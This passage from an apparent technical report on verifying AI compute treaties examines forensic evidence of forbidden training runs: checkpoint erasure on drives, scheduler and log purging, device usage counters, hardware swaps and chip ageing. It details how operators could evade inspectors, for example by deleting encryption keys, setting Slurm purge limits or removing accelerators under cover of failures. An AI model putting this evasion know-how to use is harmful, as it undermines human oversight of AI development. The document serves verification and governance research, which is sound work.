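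An operator can use any of these methods except physical destruction on all its drives at once, so erasing a thousand drives takes hardly longer than erasing one. It can finish overwriting in a single night. It can finish either of the two faster methods while inspectors are still at the gate, so even unannounced visits would not prevent their use. If the operator has prepared for this, the persistence time of anything on its own drives is practically zero, so inspectors would have to catch the training run while it was in progress.

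Wiping or destroying a drive can leave signs. A destroyed drive is missing from the inventory, which inspectors will notice if they recorded serial numbers on an earlier visit. An intact but blank drive is weaker evidence, because data centers have good reasons to wipe drives, such as a customer leaving. Drives may also keep a count of how much data has been written to them, which may survive a wipe, but it does not show what the data was.

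### Encryption and striping

Many drives encrypt everything they store, and on a self-encrypting drive the user cannot switch this off. Cryptographic erase works by destroying the key. Inspectors could then read every chip in the drive and get only apparently random bytes. They would face the same problem with an unwiped encrypted drive if the operator refused to hand over the key.

Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that deleting the encryption key is not enough to erase a drive if someone stored data on it before turning encryption on, or if a copy of the key exists in a backup or in escrow (held by a third party for safekeeping). An agreement could require operators to deposit their keys in escrow, so that drives wiped by deleting the key could be read again. This would work only against careless operators, because a careful one could encrypt the forbidden checkpoints a second time with a key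 that it never deposits.

Wei and colleagues point out that nobody can verify key deletion, even by taking the drive apart. They had found faults in other erase commands, so they thought it too optimistic to trust manufacturers to implement this one correctly. An operator with a lot to hide might therefore wipe the drive in a second way, which takes a few more minutes.

Striping, which spreads each file over many drives, also makes recovery harder. In large training runs, every accelerator saves its own part of the checkpoint. DeepSeek's storage system then cuts the data into chunks and records where in the checkpoint each group of weights begins. Without such an index, an investigator who recovers the chunks has no labels showing which weights they contain.

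Suppose a 14 TB checkpoint is split across 1,000 drives, 14 GB on each, with no redundancy. If investigators have a 99% chance of recovering the full share from any one drive, independently of the others, their chance of recovering the whole checkpoint is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Storage systems add redundancy to survive the loss of a few drives, which improves these odds, but complete recovery remains unlikely after any serious attempt at deletion.

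Finding a fragment is much easier. If each drive has only a 1% chance of still holding a readable piece, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is above 99.99%. This also assumes the drives are independent. In practice they are not, because an operator usually buys many drives of the same model and sends them all the same command, which probably works on all of them if it works on one. Striping therefore helps inspectors mainly when the operator has been careless with a few of its servers.

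### Hard disks, tape and backups

Checkpoints are also stored on hard disks. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes ByteCheckpoint, a system that manages checkpoints on a mixture of flash and hard-disk servers. Hard disks are better for inspectors in one respect, because most of them don't erase deleted data on their own. The data stays on the magnetic surface until the system writes something else there. King and Vidas recovered practically all of both files from their hard disk after simple deletion.

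Deliberate erasure is slower on hard disks than on flash drives, but very reliable. A 24 TB disk that writes 250 MB per second needs about 27 hours to overwrite, eight times as long as the flash drive in the table. But the disk writes new data directly over the old, so one pass is normally enough. Wei and colleagues knew of no public demonstration of bulk data recovery from an overwritten hard disk. Data may survive only in sectors that the disk has retired as faulty. Demagnetizing a hard disk is faster than overwriting it, but does not work on flash. When Wei and colleagues tried it on seven flash chips, all the data survived.

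Tape lasts longer than other storage media if nobody interferes with it. An LTO-9 cartridge holds 18 TB, enough for a full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, and can stay readable on a shelf for decades. Because a shelved cartridge is not connected to any machine, a command that wipes every drive in the building does not erase it, but a person can also easily carry it out in a bag.

Backups are a risk to the operator because they give it more places to clean. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organization knows where its sensitive data is, and warn that it will otherwise probably lose control of some of it. The obvious risks are automatic backups and copies on engineers' own servers. Drives that fail during the training run are also a risk, because the operator cannot overwrite them, and the data leaves its control if it returns them to the manufacturer under warranty. If one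 drive in a hundred fails each year, a system of 1,000 drives loses about one a month.

A company that cheats in a hurry, against its own government's wishes, may well make one of these mistakes. A state that plans a secret training run can avoid them by forbidding backups, keeping its broken drives and using a separate storage system from the start. Honest developers also delete checkpoints, so missing checkpoints are not currently evidence of cheating. A duty to retain them would make their absence a violation, which would help more than better recovery techniques.

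### What a recovered fragment would prove

If inspectors find readable data, perhaps a few megabytes on a drive that the operator forgot, they must first establish that it comes from a neural network. The distribution of byte values helps. Trained weights cluster closely around zero, so in a common 16-bit format the first byte of nearly every number takes one of a few dozen values. Encrypted data uses all 256 possible values about equally often, and text has its own patterns.

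Weights alone do not show that anyone trained a model on the site. The operator may have downloaded a public model or licensed one, and a data center needs the weights of any model it runs for customers. The optimizer's running averages are stronger evidence, because only training uses them. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) notes that training cannot restart successfully without this optimizer state. The optimizer state makes up most of a full checkpoint, so a random fragment is more likely to come from it than from the 16-bit weights. One of the two averages is also easy to recognize, because it is an average of squares and so contains no negative numbers.

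Even so, permitted training leaves the same kind of data, and a fragment does not reveal how much computation the run used. A complete checkpoint might, because it also includes the position the run had reached in its training data, according to *FastPersist* (2024). Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) processed. A run that had processed 17 trillion tokens with a trillion-parameter model, all parameters active for every token, would have used about 10^26 FLOP. But the record of the position is tiny compared with the weights, so it is easy to lose or change.

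To identify the model, inspectors need something to compare the fragment with. If they have a full copy of a suspected model, a fragment as small as 4 kB is enough. It contains about 2,000 16-bit weights, and the chance that two independently trained models share that many values in the same order is negligible. A hash of the finished model is much less useful, because it matches only a complete and unaltered file. Hashes of small chunks would work better, if the inspectors' chunks begin and end in the same places as the chunks originally hashed.

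Exact comparison also fails if the fragment comes from an earlier stage of training, when nearly every weight was slightly different. Investigators then have to work out whether one set of weights derives from another. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* mentions fingerprinting and comparison with a known baseline for this purpose, but treats such techniques as indicators, not automatic proof, because in large models they are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce.

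For a secret run, the inspectors have no copy of the model, so they can only compare the fragment with the models that the operator has declared and any public models they can obtain. A match would give them an innocent explanation. Otherwise, they have data structures from the training of an unknown model, which are grounds for questions but could be left over from a failed experiment. They also may not know how old the fragment is, because file dates come from the server's clock, which the operator controls, and a bare fragment has no date. The operator could say that the run took place before the agreement came into force.

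An operator can also plant evidence. Filling the storage system with genuine checkpoints of a declared model takes only disk space, and it can make it look as if the accelerators spent a month training that model when they did not. Inspectors can test the checkpoints by repeating the training between two of them, as some proposed audits would. But if the checkpoints are genuine, the test confirms only that someone did this training at some time, possibly in a different month or building.

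### The model that the violator keeps

A violator can delete every checkpoint, but it presumably wants to keep the model it trained. A complete copy is better evidence than any recovered fragment because inspectors can count its parameters, test what it can do and compare it with the declared models. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* ranks nine kinds of AI evidence by how quickly they decay and places weights and checkpoints among the two most stable. However, it notes that investigators who do not already hold them cannot get them.

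An operator could keep the weights from inspectors by copying them to a portable drive and removing it from the site. Copying 2 TB of weights to a fast drive takes less than seven minutes, and the drive fits in a pocket. Network taps like those Cankaya and colleagues propose would not detect a drive that someone carries out. The operator can encrypt the copy so that it looks like any other encrypted file. The operator can also reduce the precision of the weights to 4 bits each, which shrinks the model to half a terabyte, usually with a small loss of quality.

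Running the model takes far less equipment than training it. The 16-bit weights fit in the memory of eleven B200 chips, so two ordinary eight-chip servers can run it. At the reference facility's 1.4 kW per accelerator, the servers would draw about 22 kW, less than 1/400 of the 10 MW above which satellites reliably detect a data center. Inspectors who search only the training site therefore have no reason to expect to find the model there.

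The risk of exposure grows with the number of people who use the model. A company that sells access has to explain to customers, and soon to inspectors, where such a capable system came from. A state that wants the model for code-breaking or weapons research can instead confine it to a few servers in a laboratory that the agreement may not cover.

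## Job schedulers, system logs and company compute records

Even if a violator moves its finished model to another building, software at the training site will have recorded the run in several places. These records are tiny compared with checkpoints, so an operator can easily keep them for years, but they are also much easier to falsify.

### The records of one training job

Suppose an engineer submits a 10^26 FLOP training run that uses the whole reference facility to the job scheduler, which on many AI clusters is an open-source program called Slurm. Slurm's accounting database records the job in a line with the engineer's user name, the machines, the start and end times, and whether the job finished or failed. With eight accelerators per machine, the line would show 12,500 machines in use for 29 days, or about 69 million chip-hours. In practice, hardware failures would force restarts,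 so the run would take up many lines.

Some clusters use Kubernetes instead, which mainly keeps online services running and has no comparable accounting database. It records events, such as a program starting on a machine, but deletes them after an hour by default.

Other software records different details of the same job. Each machine's operating system logs logins, program starts and faults. The training code sends its settings and error measurements to an experiment tracker, which engineers use to follow progress. The code is in a repository, usually Git, that shows who changed what. Network equipment may keep flow records of which addresses exchanged data. Payments for the chips also leave financial records.

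| Record | What an entry contains | Usual retention | Who can alter or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm database | User, machines, start, end, outcome | No limit | Scheduler and database administrators |
| Kubernetes events | Program, machine, time, what happened | 1 hour | Cluster administrators |
| Host logs | Time, program, message | Until the log reaches its size limit, often 4 GB | The machine's administrators |
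| Experiment tracker | User, settings, error over time | Until someone deletes it | Project members and whoever hosts the tracker |
| Code repository | Author, date, changes to the code | No limit | Repository administrators |
| Flow records | Addresses, start, end, amount of data | Set by the operator, often weeks | Network administrators |
| Billing | Customer, chip type, hours, price | Years, under tax and accounting laws | Finance staff and the cloud provider |

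The scheduler's entry shows only that somebody reserved the machines. The job's name is whatever the user typed, so inspectors need the experiment tracker or the code to learn that the job was training. They also need the chips' utilization to convert chip-hours into FLOP. An operator that trained at 40% utilization could halve the apparent size of the run by claiming 20%, about what Microsoft AI reported for its larger cluster.

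Network flow records help most when a run spans several sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* suggests that inspectors at one site may find evidence linking it to the rest of the network, although an evader can make this difficult with encrypted tunnels and misleading traffic. Within a site, flow records often leave out the fast links between accelerators, which carry most of the training traffic.

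### How an operator can purge job records

Slurm's default settings help inspectors. The software never purges job records unless the operator sets a time limit, according to *slurmdbd.conf*, the manual page for the accounting database from Slurm's developer, SchedMD. The operator can set that limit in months, days or hours, and the manual's example is 12 hours. Purged records are lost unless the operator has also turned on archiving, which is off by default. Even with archiving on, Slurm saves the archive by default in a directory for temporary files, which many systems empty when they restart.

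Besides records of individual jobs, Slurm keeps usage totals for each cluster and account, and these have their own purge setting. If an operator deletes the job records but forgets the totals, inspectors will find millions of chip-hours of use with no matching jobs.

Honest operators also purge records. In the support ticket *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?* (SchedMD, 2025), an administrator described using Slurm's purge settings to keep a database manageable. Slurm can store the script that started each job, which is better evidence of what the job did than its name, but SchedMD replied that purging the job records also removes these scripts.

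### Why administrators can rewrite the history

Comparing records can expose a false entry made by someone who can alter only one system. At most companies, however, a small group of administrators has full rights over the scheduler, the host logs, the repository and the clocks that date the entries, so they can change all the records to agree.

Slurm does little to protect its records. Its configuration file contains the database password, so whoever runs the accounting server can reach the records directly. Slurm logs administrative changes, but the operator can purge that log too. SchedMD requires a backup accounting server to use the same database, so it does not provide a second copy.

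The easiest way for an operator to falsify a record is to label a training job as inference when it starts, which requires no later editing. A fingerprint of the entry filed with the Verifier would stop anyone from changing it later, but it would also preserve the false label.

An operator can also keep the run out of the scheduler altogether, but it then has to account for the 69 million chip-hours in some other way. If it says the chips were serving customers, inspectors can ask who paid. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $140 million, and real customers would have their own invoices. The operator would do better to claim that its own staff used the chips for inference, since internal use involves no outside customers or invoices.

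### Copies outside the administrators' control

Log entries are small and useful, so people copy them widely. Automatic backups may preserve a database as it was before anyone edited it. Companies that use an outside vendor's experiment tracker or log-analysis service send that vendor a copy of the data during training. They can usually ask the vendor to delete it, but the vendor may have its own backups.

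Customers cannot alter or delete a cloud provider's billing records, which makes those records useful evidence when inspectors investigate a small developer. But some leading AI companies have exclusive partnerships with the large cloud companies, so their provider may share an interest in the training run.

Staff devices are harder to control. An engineer's laptop may hold chat messages about a failed machine, alerts from the night shift, or a full copy of the code repository. Git computes each change's identifier partly from the previous one, so rewriting an old change also changes every later identifier. One forgotten laptop with the original history is enough to show that someone rewrote it. Inspectors would still need to find the laptop and have the right to search it.

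### Finding a run among millions of entries

If inspectors obtain genuine records, they can sort the jobs by size. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors audit the purpose of the jobs that use the most compute. An operator can try to evade this by splitting one run into many smaller jobs under different accounts. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring and conclude that it can likely be detected, under realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can see. Their conclusion is less helpful when the operator owns the data center and supplies the data itself.

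Reading the records in detail is expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent research organization, investigated a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face that involved AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to read them, and had to ask OpenAI several times to raise its usage limit, which ended up at ten times its starting level. Treaty inspectors could hardly rely on the inspected party to provide the tools for reading its own records.

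### The compute disclosures proposed in November 2026

Ordinary company logs have gaps because nobody designed them for inspection. In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposed that companies keep records for this purpose. Under the plan in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), AI companies would regularly report how they use their computing power, and outside auditors would verify the reports. The aim is to slow the development of more capable AI by limiting the share of compute that goes into it.

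A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the steps:

1. The company logs every workload with its chip-hours, chip type, time window and user. For research jobs, the log also includes the code and datasets, and points to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it includes the model and the number of tokens, plus a transcript unless the customer has an agreement that forbids keeping one.
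2. The company converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, estimates idle time, and classifies the workloads with a mixture of AI and human judgment. The main distinction is whether the work makes AI more capable.
3. It publishes the resulting shares, for example every two weeks. In the illustration that Dean and Larsen give, 64% goes to research on capabilities, 19% to serving customers and 7% is idle.
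4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Each report would also describe a random sample of the projects that the company classes as not improving capabilities, perhaps 30 of them, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. If a disguised training run used 10% of the compute in that class, the chance that the sample would include it would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. For a run that used 1%, the chance would be only 26%. Even if the run were drawn, the auditor would have to check whether its description was accurate, since the company writes it.

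This is close to the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe for treaties, but a treaty threshold limits the FLOP of a single training run, while this kind of disclosure limits a category's share of all compute. A company could stay within its permitted share and still use much of it for one very large run. An auditor would see such a run in the underlying log, but not in the published percentages.

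### Weaknesses and the 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen do not think this baseline version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They identify seven attacks on it. Five target the logging, for example by keeping work out of the database or recording it wrongly. The other two are using computing power outside the company and misclassifying capabilities research.

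These last two risks particularly worry Dean and Larsen because they can happen without an outright lie. Staff who know that a category of work is limited may describe borderline work so that it falls outside the category. Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities work is hard to define precisely. Executives may also deceive the auditor, and groups inside the company may hide work from their own leadership. Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the reports in documents where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of AI companies and later in financial disclosures.

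Outside critics have similar doubts. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that limits on inputs such as compute are fairly easy to game. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that ambiguities in how companies count compute create loopholes in rules with thresholds.

Dean and Larsen estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. This is a forecast, not a result from an actual audit, and it assumes that companies adopt the extra measures and that the auditor gets the access needed to apply them. It also assumes that the auditor knows about all the chips, because checking a log cannot limit the error from a data center that the log omits. Lifland therefore wants auditors to verify the inventory of computing power as well as its use. In the blog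 edition of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. If the error is 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research, the cap in Larsen and Dean's slowdown estimate, might really be using 21%. That would weaken the slowdown but still be far below the 64% in their illustration. The same error is more serious for a treaty with a FLOP threshold. At the reference facility, it amounts to 144,000 chip-hours a day, enough for an operator to complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about five days or a 10^26 FLOP run in about 16 months.

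Evidence from outside the log could narrow the margin. For example, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks declared work against the electric current the chips draw.

### Companies and states as opponents

A company facing a domestic auditor usually does not control its software vendors or the courts. The government can also protect employees who report a violation, and it can seize servers before administrators finish editing the records on them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify compute shares if the penalties were harsh, but it still describes auditors with privileged employees' access as the better option.

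A voluntary audit is also easier because a company that joins wants others to believe its figures, which gives it a reason to open its systems. But the company can leave when the audit becomes inconvenient.

Under a treaty, the government may have ordered the forbidden run, and it can threaten anyone who talks and make domestic vendors change their copies of the records. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* takes as its hardest case two hostile states with the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world. Such a state might also break into a foreign vendor's systems to alter the records. The article calls for evidence about individual workloads because it considers overall figures, such as the split between training and inference, insufficient against covert development.

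The difference also affects how many people can safely know about a false record. If 50 people know, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If fear of the state reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 5%, even though the administrators have the same access to the logs.

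## Usage counters in accelerators, drives and server controllers

Accelerators, drives and server controllers keep records separate from the logs an operator might edit. An accelerator counts memory errors, a drive counts the data it writes, and a controller, the small computer that supervises each server, records faults. Manufacturers built these counters for repairs and warranty claims, so they measure use only indirectly. But inspectors can read them quickly, and some last as long as the device.

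### What two readings show

Most of the counters are running totals without dates. A single reading shows only how much a device has done since it left the factory or was last reset. If inspectors read the same device on two visits, they can subtract the first total from the second to get the use in between.

Suppose a device normally adds b to its total each day, but adds r each day during a forbidden run of D days. Over an inspection interval of I days, it then adds

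b(I − D) + rD

instead of bI, which is an excess of (r − b)D. The excess stays the same however long the interval is, while the ordinary use around it grows, so infrequent visits make it harder to notice.

Usage totals are much better for exposing work that an operator denies than for distinguishing training from permitted work. For example, an accelerator might draw 400 W on average when it serves customers and 600 W when it trains. It would then use 864 kWh in 90 days of inference. If 29 of those days went to training, it would use about 1,003 kWh, or 16% more, but a busier quarter for the service could also explain that increase. If the operator had instead declared the accelerator idle at 70 W for those 29 days, inspectors would expect about 49 kWh for that period and find 418 kWh.

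### Accelerators

NVIDIA's accelerators keep some totals only while the driver (the software the server uses to control the accelerator) stays loaded. They save others in the InfoROM, a small permanent memory on the board.

| Counter | What it measures | Dates | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy total | Energy used, in millijoules | None | Until the driver reloads |
| Recent error counts | Memory errors since the driver loaded | None | Until the driver reloads |
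| Lifetime error counts | Memory errors since manufacture | None | Life of the device |
| Remapped rows | Faulty rows of memory that spare rows have replaced | None | Life of the device |
| Driver-loaded time | Seconds with the driver loaded | None | Life of the device |
| Job list | Running time and use of each program | Start times | Until newer jobs overwrite it or an administrator clears it |

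The energy total would be the most useful counter for the two-visit method, but it rarely lasts long enough. It covers only the time since the last driver reload, according to *device_get_total_energy_consumption*, NVIDIA's reference page for the function that reads it. A reboot or a power cut reloads the driver, so one routine software update between visits makes the two readings impossible to compare. Unless an administrator has set the driver to stay loaded, Linux unloads it whenever no program is using the accelerator, so the total may restart several times a day.

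An accelerator's energy counter may also be inaccurate. In *Value from nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption seems to be off by a factor*, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum described an idle accelerator that drew about 32 W, or 160 J every five seconds, while its counter rose by only 70 to 100 J in that time.

Driver-loaded time survives reboots. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026) defines it as a cumulative number of seconds, so a 29-day run would add about 2.5 million. If the driver always stays loaded, the total shows only how long the server was on. If it unloads between programs, the total is close to the time that programs spent using the accelerator. In both cases, inspectors can use the total to disprove a claim that hardware was out of use. If an operator says that 30,000 of the reference facility's accelerators were switched off all quarter, their totals should not have increased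 during that quarter.

Lifetime error counts are harder to clear than recent ones. Arch Linux's *nvidia-smi*, a copy of the manual for NVIDIA's monitoring tool, says the tool cannot clear them on Ampere or newer GPUs, which include the H100. This limits ordinary administrators, but NVIDIA may have other tools.

Memory errors are too rare and random for inspectors to learn much from one accelerator's count. If a busy accelerator recorded one error every 100 days on average (an illustrative rate), about three in four would record none during a 29-day run. Across 100,000 accelerators, however, the total count would rise by about 29,000, give or take 170, so a busy month might stand out from an idle one. Inspectors would first have to measure how error rates differ between busy and idle accelerators, and allow for heat and age.

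Remapped rows are mainly evidence of faulty memory, but they can help inspectors recognize a device. Each remapping lasts for the accelerator's life, and an accelerator can have up to 512, according to NVIDIA's *Row Remapping*. If inspectors find five remapped rows on an accelerator in March and none in June, somebody has either replaced the accelerator or altered its records.

One value in the manual is more closely related to training. Some newer NVIDIA accelerators have a circuit that smooths the power swings that each training iteration causes. The circuit wears out with use, and Arch Linux lists a reading for the percentage of its life remaining. A drop in that percentage between visits would suggest the kind of synchronized work that training involves. But inspectors would need to know how fast a typical run wears the circuit out, and an operator could leave the smoothing off if its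 power supply can handle the swings.

### Drives and hourly checkpoints

NVMe drives keep a health log that covers the life of the drive's controller and survives power cuts, according to Microsoft. The log includes the amount of data written, the time the drive has been on, and an estimate of how much of the drive's life has been used.

Suppose an operator saves a full 14 TB checkpoint every hour for 29 days. That makes 696 checkpoints and about 9.7 PB of data, or 9.7 TB per drive if spread evenly across 1,000 drives. The table shows what this would add to the log of a 7.68 TB drive built to withstand one full write a day for five years, a common rating for data-center drives.

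| Value in the health log | Added by the run | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Data written | 9.7 TB | Permitted work also writes data |
| Busy time | About half an hour, at 5 GB per second | Permitted work also keeps the drive busy |
| Power-on hours | Up to 696 | Other work on the same server adds as many |
| Percentage of life used | 0.07 | The drive reports only whole percentages |

The percentage is too coarse to help. ManKier's *nvme_smart_log* describes it as the manufacturer's own estimate, updated once per power-on hour and able to exceed 100. The drive is rated for about 14,000 TB of writes, so one percentage point represents about 140 TB. Even if the operator saved checkpoints every five minutes, as DeepSeek typically does, the run would write 117 TB to each drive, which is less than one point.

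Power-on hours leave out time the controller spent in a low-power state, according to Intel. A rise smaller than the time between visits therefore does not prove that someone unplugged the drive. But the rise can never be larger than that time, so a drive that gained 2,500 hours in a 90-day quarter (2,160 hours) has a false record.

The drive counts data written in units of about half a megabyte, which is precise enough, but ordinary writing can obscure the checkpoints. If permitted work fills a tenth of the drive's capacity each day, it writes 23 TB in 30 days, 69 TB in 90 days and 280 TB in a year. The hourly checkpoints would increase the monthly total by 42%, the quarterly total by 14% and the yearly total by only 3.5%. Inspectors on a quarterly schedule would need to predict ordinary writing to within about 10%, which is difficult at a site whose customers change their habits. Five-minute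 checkpoints would be much easier to notice, since they would raise the quarterly total to 2.7 times its usual level.

The operator can also write less data by saving checkpoints less often. With one every six hours, the run would add only 1.6 TB to each drive. Systems that hold frequent checkpoints in working memory, like the one Han and colleagues designed, would also reduce writes. Overwriting a drive once to destroy evidence adds 7.68 TB to its total, nearly as much as the checkpoints did on the original schedule, while erasing the encryption key adds almost nothing.

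Some data-center drives keep more detailed records. The *Datacenter NVMe SSD Specification* from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, includes an extended health log and a persistent event log. The extended log separately totals the data physically written to the flash chips, which is normally more than the server sent because garbage collection copies data between blocks. Large sequential files such as checkpoints need little copying, so a fall in the ratio of data written to data sent would be weak evidence of such files. Someone who falsified one total would also have to keep the other consistent with it.

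The event log is one of the few device records with dates. Under the NVMe standard, it can record firmware updates, formatting and wipes. But the drive gets the time from the server, so if an operator sets the server's clock wrong, the dates in the log will be wrong too.

### Server controllers, switches and power supplies

Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small computer that runs even when the server is off. Administrators use it to restart machines remotely and check their temperature. Its event log is dated but mostly records faults, such as an overheating processor or a failed fan, so a healthy server could train for 29 days without adding an entry.

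The log is also small. Under IPMI, a long-established standard for these controllers, each entry takes 16 bytes, so a 64 kB log holds about 4,000. When the log is full, the controller either stops recording or overwrites the oldest entries, depending on its settings. An administrator can clear the whole log with one command. Many controllers then add an entry recording that the log was cleared, which gives inspectors a date to ask about.

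Entries about hardware changes may be the most useful part of a server controller's log. Many controllers record when someone opens the server's case or removes a drive or power supply. Controllers also measure power and temperature continuously, but they typically keep the readings for days, not months. Operators often copy the readings to a central monitoring system, which can keep them for years but is as easy to edit as other company logs.

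Network switches count the bytes that pass through each port. Over 29 days, a 400-gigabit-per-second port would carry about 31 PB at a quarter of its capacity and 1.3 PB at 1%. Training usually causes heavy traffic between servers, so a difference of this size could help inspectors check an operator's declaration of light work. But inference with a very large model can also spread over several servers. The totals normally return to zero when the switch restarts, and administrators can clear them at any time.

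Some server power supplies save their total operating time, along with a snapshot of their readings when a fault shuts them down. Operating time has the same limitation as a drive's power-on hours. Many power supplies also report an energy count, usually meant for calculating average power over short periods. This count can overflow and restart from zero many times between visits.

### Altered drive histories in the second-hand market

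People already falsify device counters for money. In January 2025, a reader of the German technology site heise online bought two 14 TB Seagate hard disks as new, and their standard health data looked normal. Seagate's separate FARM log showed that the drives had already run for 10,000 and 15,000 hours, as heise online's *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods* reported. Replacements from another shop had run for 22,000 hours. Seagate confirmed that the standard values can be reset.

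Hundreds of readers reported similar purchases. The site traced the drives to China, where it thinks their owners had used them to mine the cryptocurrency Chia. The fraudsters then learned to change the second log too. heise online's *Even more sophisticated* describes drives whose total hours no longer revealed the fraud, but whose hours recorded for each read-write head did. The fraudsters had also manipulated serial numbers.

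In May 2025, Malaysian officials and Seagate's security staff raided one of the workshops, a cramped storeroom outside Kuala Lumpur. They found six men, almost 700 Seagate drives and equipment for resetting health values, according to heise online's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives*. They also found Western Digital and Toshiba drives, on which fraud is harder to prove because they have no second log that resists erasure.

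A state could do this too, since six men in a storeroom managed it. It might not need to defeat the drive's protections, because manufacturers already have the tools. Seagate resets both logs when it refurbishes a drive, according to heise online's *Fraud with Seagate hard disks*, and a government could pressure a domestic drive maker to do the same. These cases involved hard disks, but flash drives also rely on their controllers to maintain the totals, so they probably have the same weakness.

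Inspectors would still have an advantage over the buyers, who had no earlier reading to compare. If an operator reset a drive to zero between visits, inspectors would see that the total had fallen. The operator would instead have to give each drive a believable value slightly above its last reading and make every other log in the drive match. A state could automate this, but it would have to know every place where the drive stores its history. The fraudsters' mistake with the read-write heads shows how easy it is to miss one.

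### Firmware and signed readings

Firmware, the software built into a device, maintains most of these counters. Anyone who can replace the firmware can make it undercount or report a smaller number than it has counted. Operators may not need to replace the firmware, because they can instead alter the server program that displays the reading.

Inspectors could avoid the operator's software by connecting a sample of devices to their own computer. This works for drive health logs and for an accelerator's lifetime totals, but unplugging an accelerator resets its energy total. They could also read some values through the server's management controller. NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* confirms that the number of remapped rows is available this way, without the operating system. But both routes read the same number from the InfoROM, so comparing them would not reveal that it was false.

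An odd reading is also not proof of cheating. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes accelerators that reported 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 lifetime errors of one type, which is the largest number that fits in 64 bits. A miscalculation produced this reading, and a driver update fixed it.

A device could sign its readings with a secret key stored in the chip. Inspectors would send the device a random number, and it would sign that number together with its usage totals, so the operator could not present an old, lower reading as a new one. The signature shows which device produced the reading and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the firmware counted correctly. To trust the count, inspectors also need secure boot, which makes the device run only firmware that the manufacturer has approved.

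They would then have to trust the manufacturer, which could approve firmware that undercounts. This is a serious problem between rival states, because the company that designs the chips may be based in one of them. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification, and say that insecure chips may need to be replaced.

None of the lasting accelerator totals counts FLOP. Ansari notes that the H100 has performance counters for FLOP, memory accesses and traffic between chips, which NVIDIA designed for debugging and software can access through the firmware. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest way to meter computation on the chip, but the least secure against an operator trying to cheat. The alternatives are security circuits spread across the chip or a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. Ansari cites an estimate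 that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and another 4 years to deploy them widely enough.

A signed FLOP total would suit the two-visit method well. A 10^26 FLOP run on the reference facility would add 10^21 FLOP to each accelerator's total. A 64-bit counter of single operations would overflow about every 13 hours during such a run, so the chip would have to count in larger units, such as billions of operations. The total would also include permitted inference, and inspectors would still have to subtract the work the operator could account for.

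### Swapped parts and serial numbers

An operator can swap hardware instead of falsifying any counters. It could install a second set of drives for the forbidden run and put the original ones back before the inspection. The original drives would show no writes from the run, and their power-on hours would show only that they had been off.

Inspectors therefore need to record the serial numbers of accelerators, drives, servers and power supplies on the first visit. Otherwise, they cannot know that two readings come from the same device, and the difference between the readings is meaningless. NVIDIA says the serial number an accelerator reports cannot be changed and matches the one printed on the board. Inspectors should compare both numbers with the manufacturer's sales records, because the drive fraudsters also used false labels.

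The list shows which devices are missing or new. To detect a drive that was removed and later returned, inspectors have to compare its hours with those of its server. If the server ran all quarter and its drives gained only two-thirds as many hours, the operator has to explain the gap, though low-power states may account for some of it. Tamper-evident seals on the drive bays would also help if inspectors had fitted them beforehand.

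An operator can hide some deliberate removals of hardware among routine replacements. A system of 1,000 drives loses only a few each quarter, so 300 new serial numbers would be suspicious. Removed accelerators are harder to detect because the reference facility would replace 1,250 each quarter, assuming a failure rate of 5% a year. If the operator reported 1,250 working accelerators as failed and moved them to another site, they could complete a 10^24 FLOP run, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in about 23 days at 40% utilization. Inspectors therefore need to see the failed accelerators, or confirm with the manufacturer that it received them, rather than rely on a list.

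## Ageing of chips as a record of use

Voltage, heat and current slowly damage an accelerator's transistors and wiring while it runs. Firmware does not maintain this physical record of use, so it remains even if the operator falsifies every counter in the accelerator. *Transistor Aging* (Keane and Kim, 2011) compares the damage to wear on a car, except that a microprocessor has no gauge to show it. If inspectors could measure the wear, they would have a trace of past use that does not depend on the operator keeping records.

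### How use changes silicon

A transistor is a switch. Its gate sits on a thin insulating layer, and a voltage on the gate lets current flow through the channel underneath. The switch turns on when the gate voltage reaches a level called the threshold voltage. Ageing raises this threshold, so the transistor passes less current and the circuits built from it become slower.

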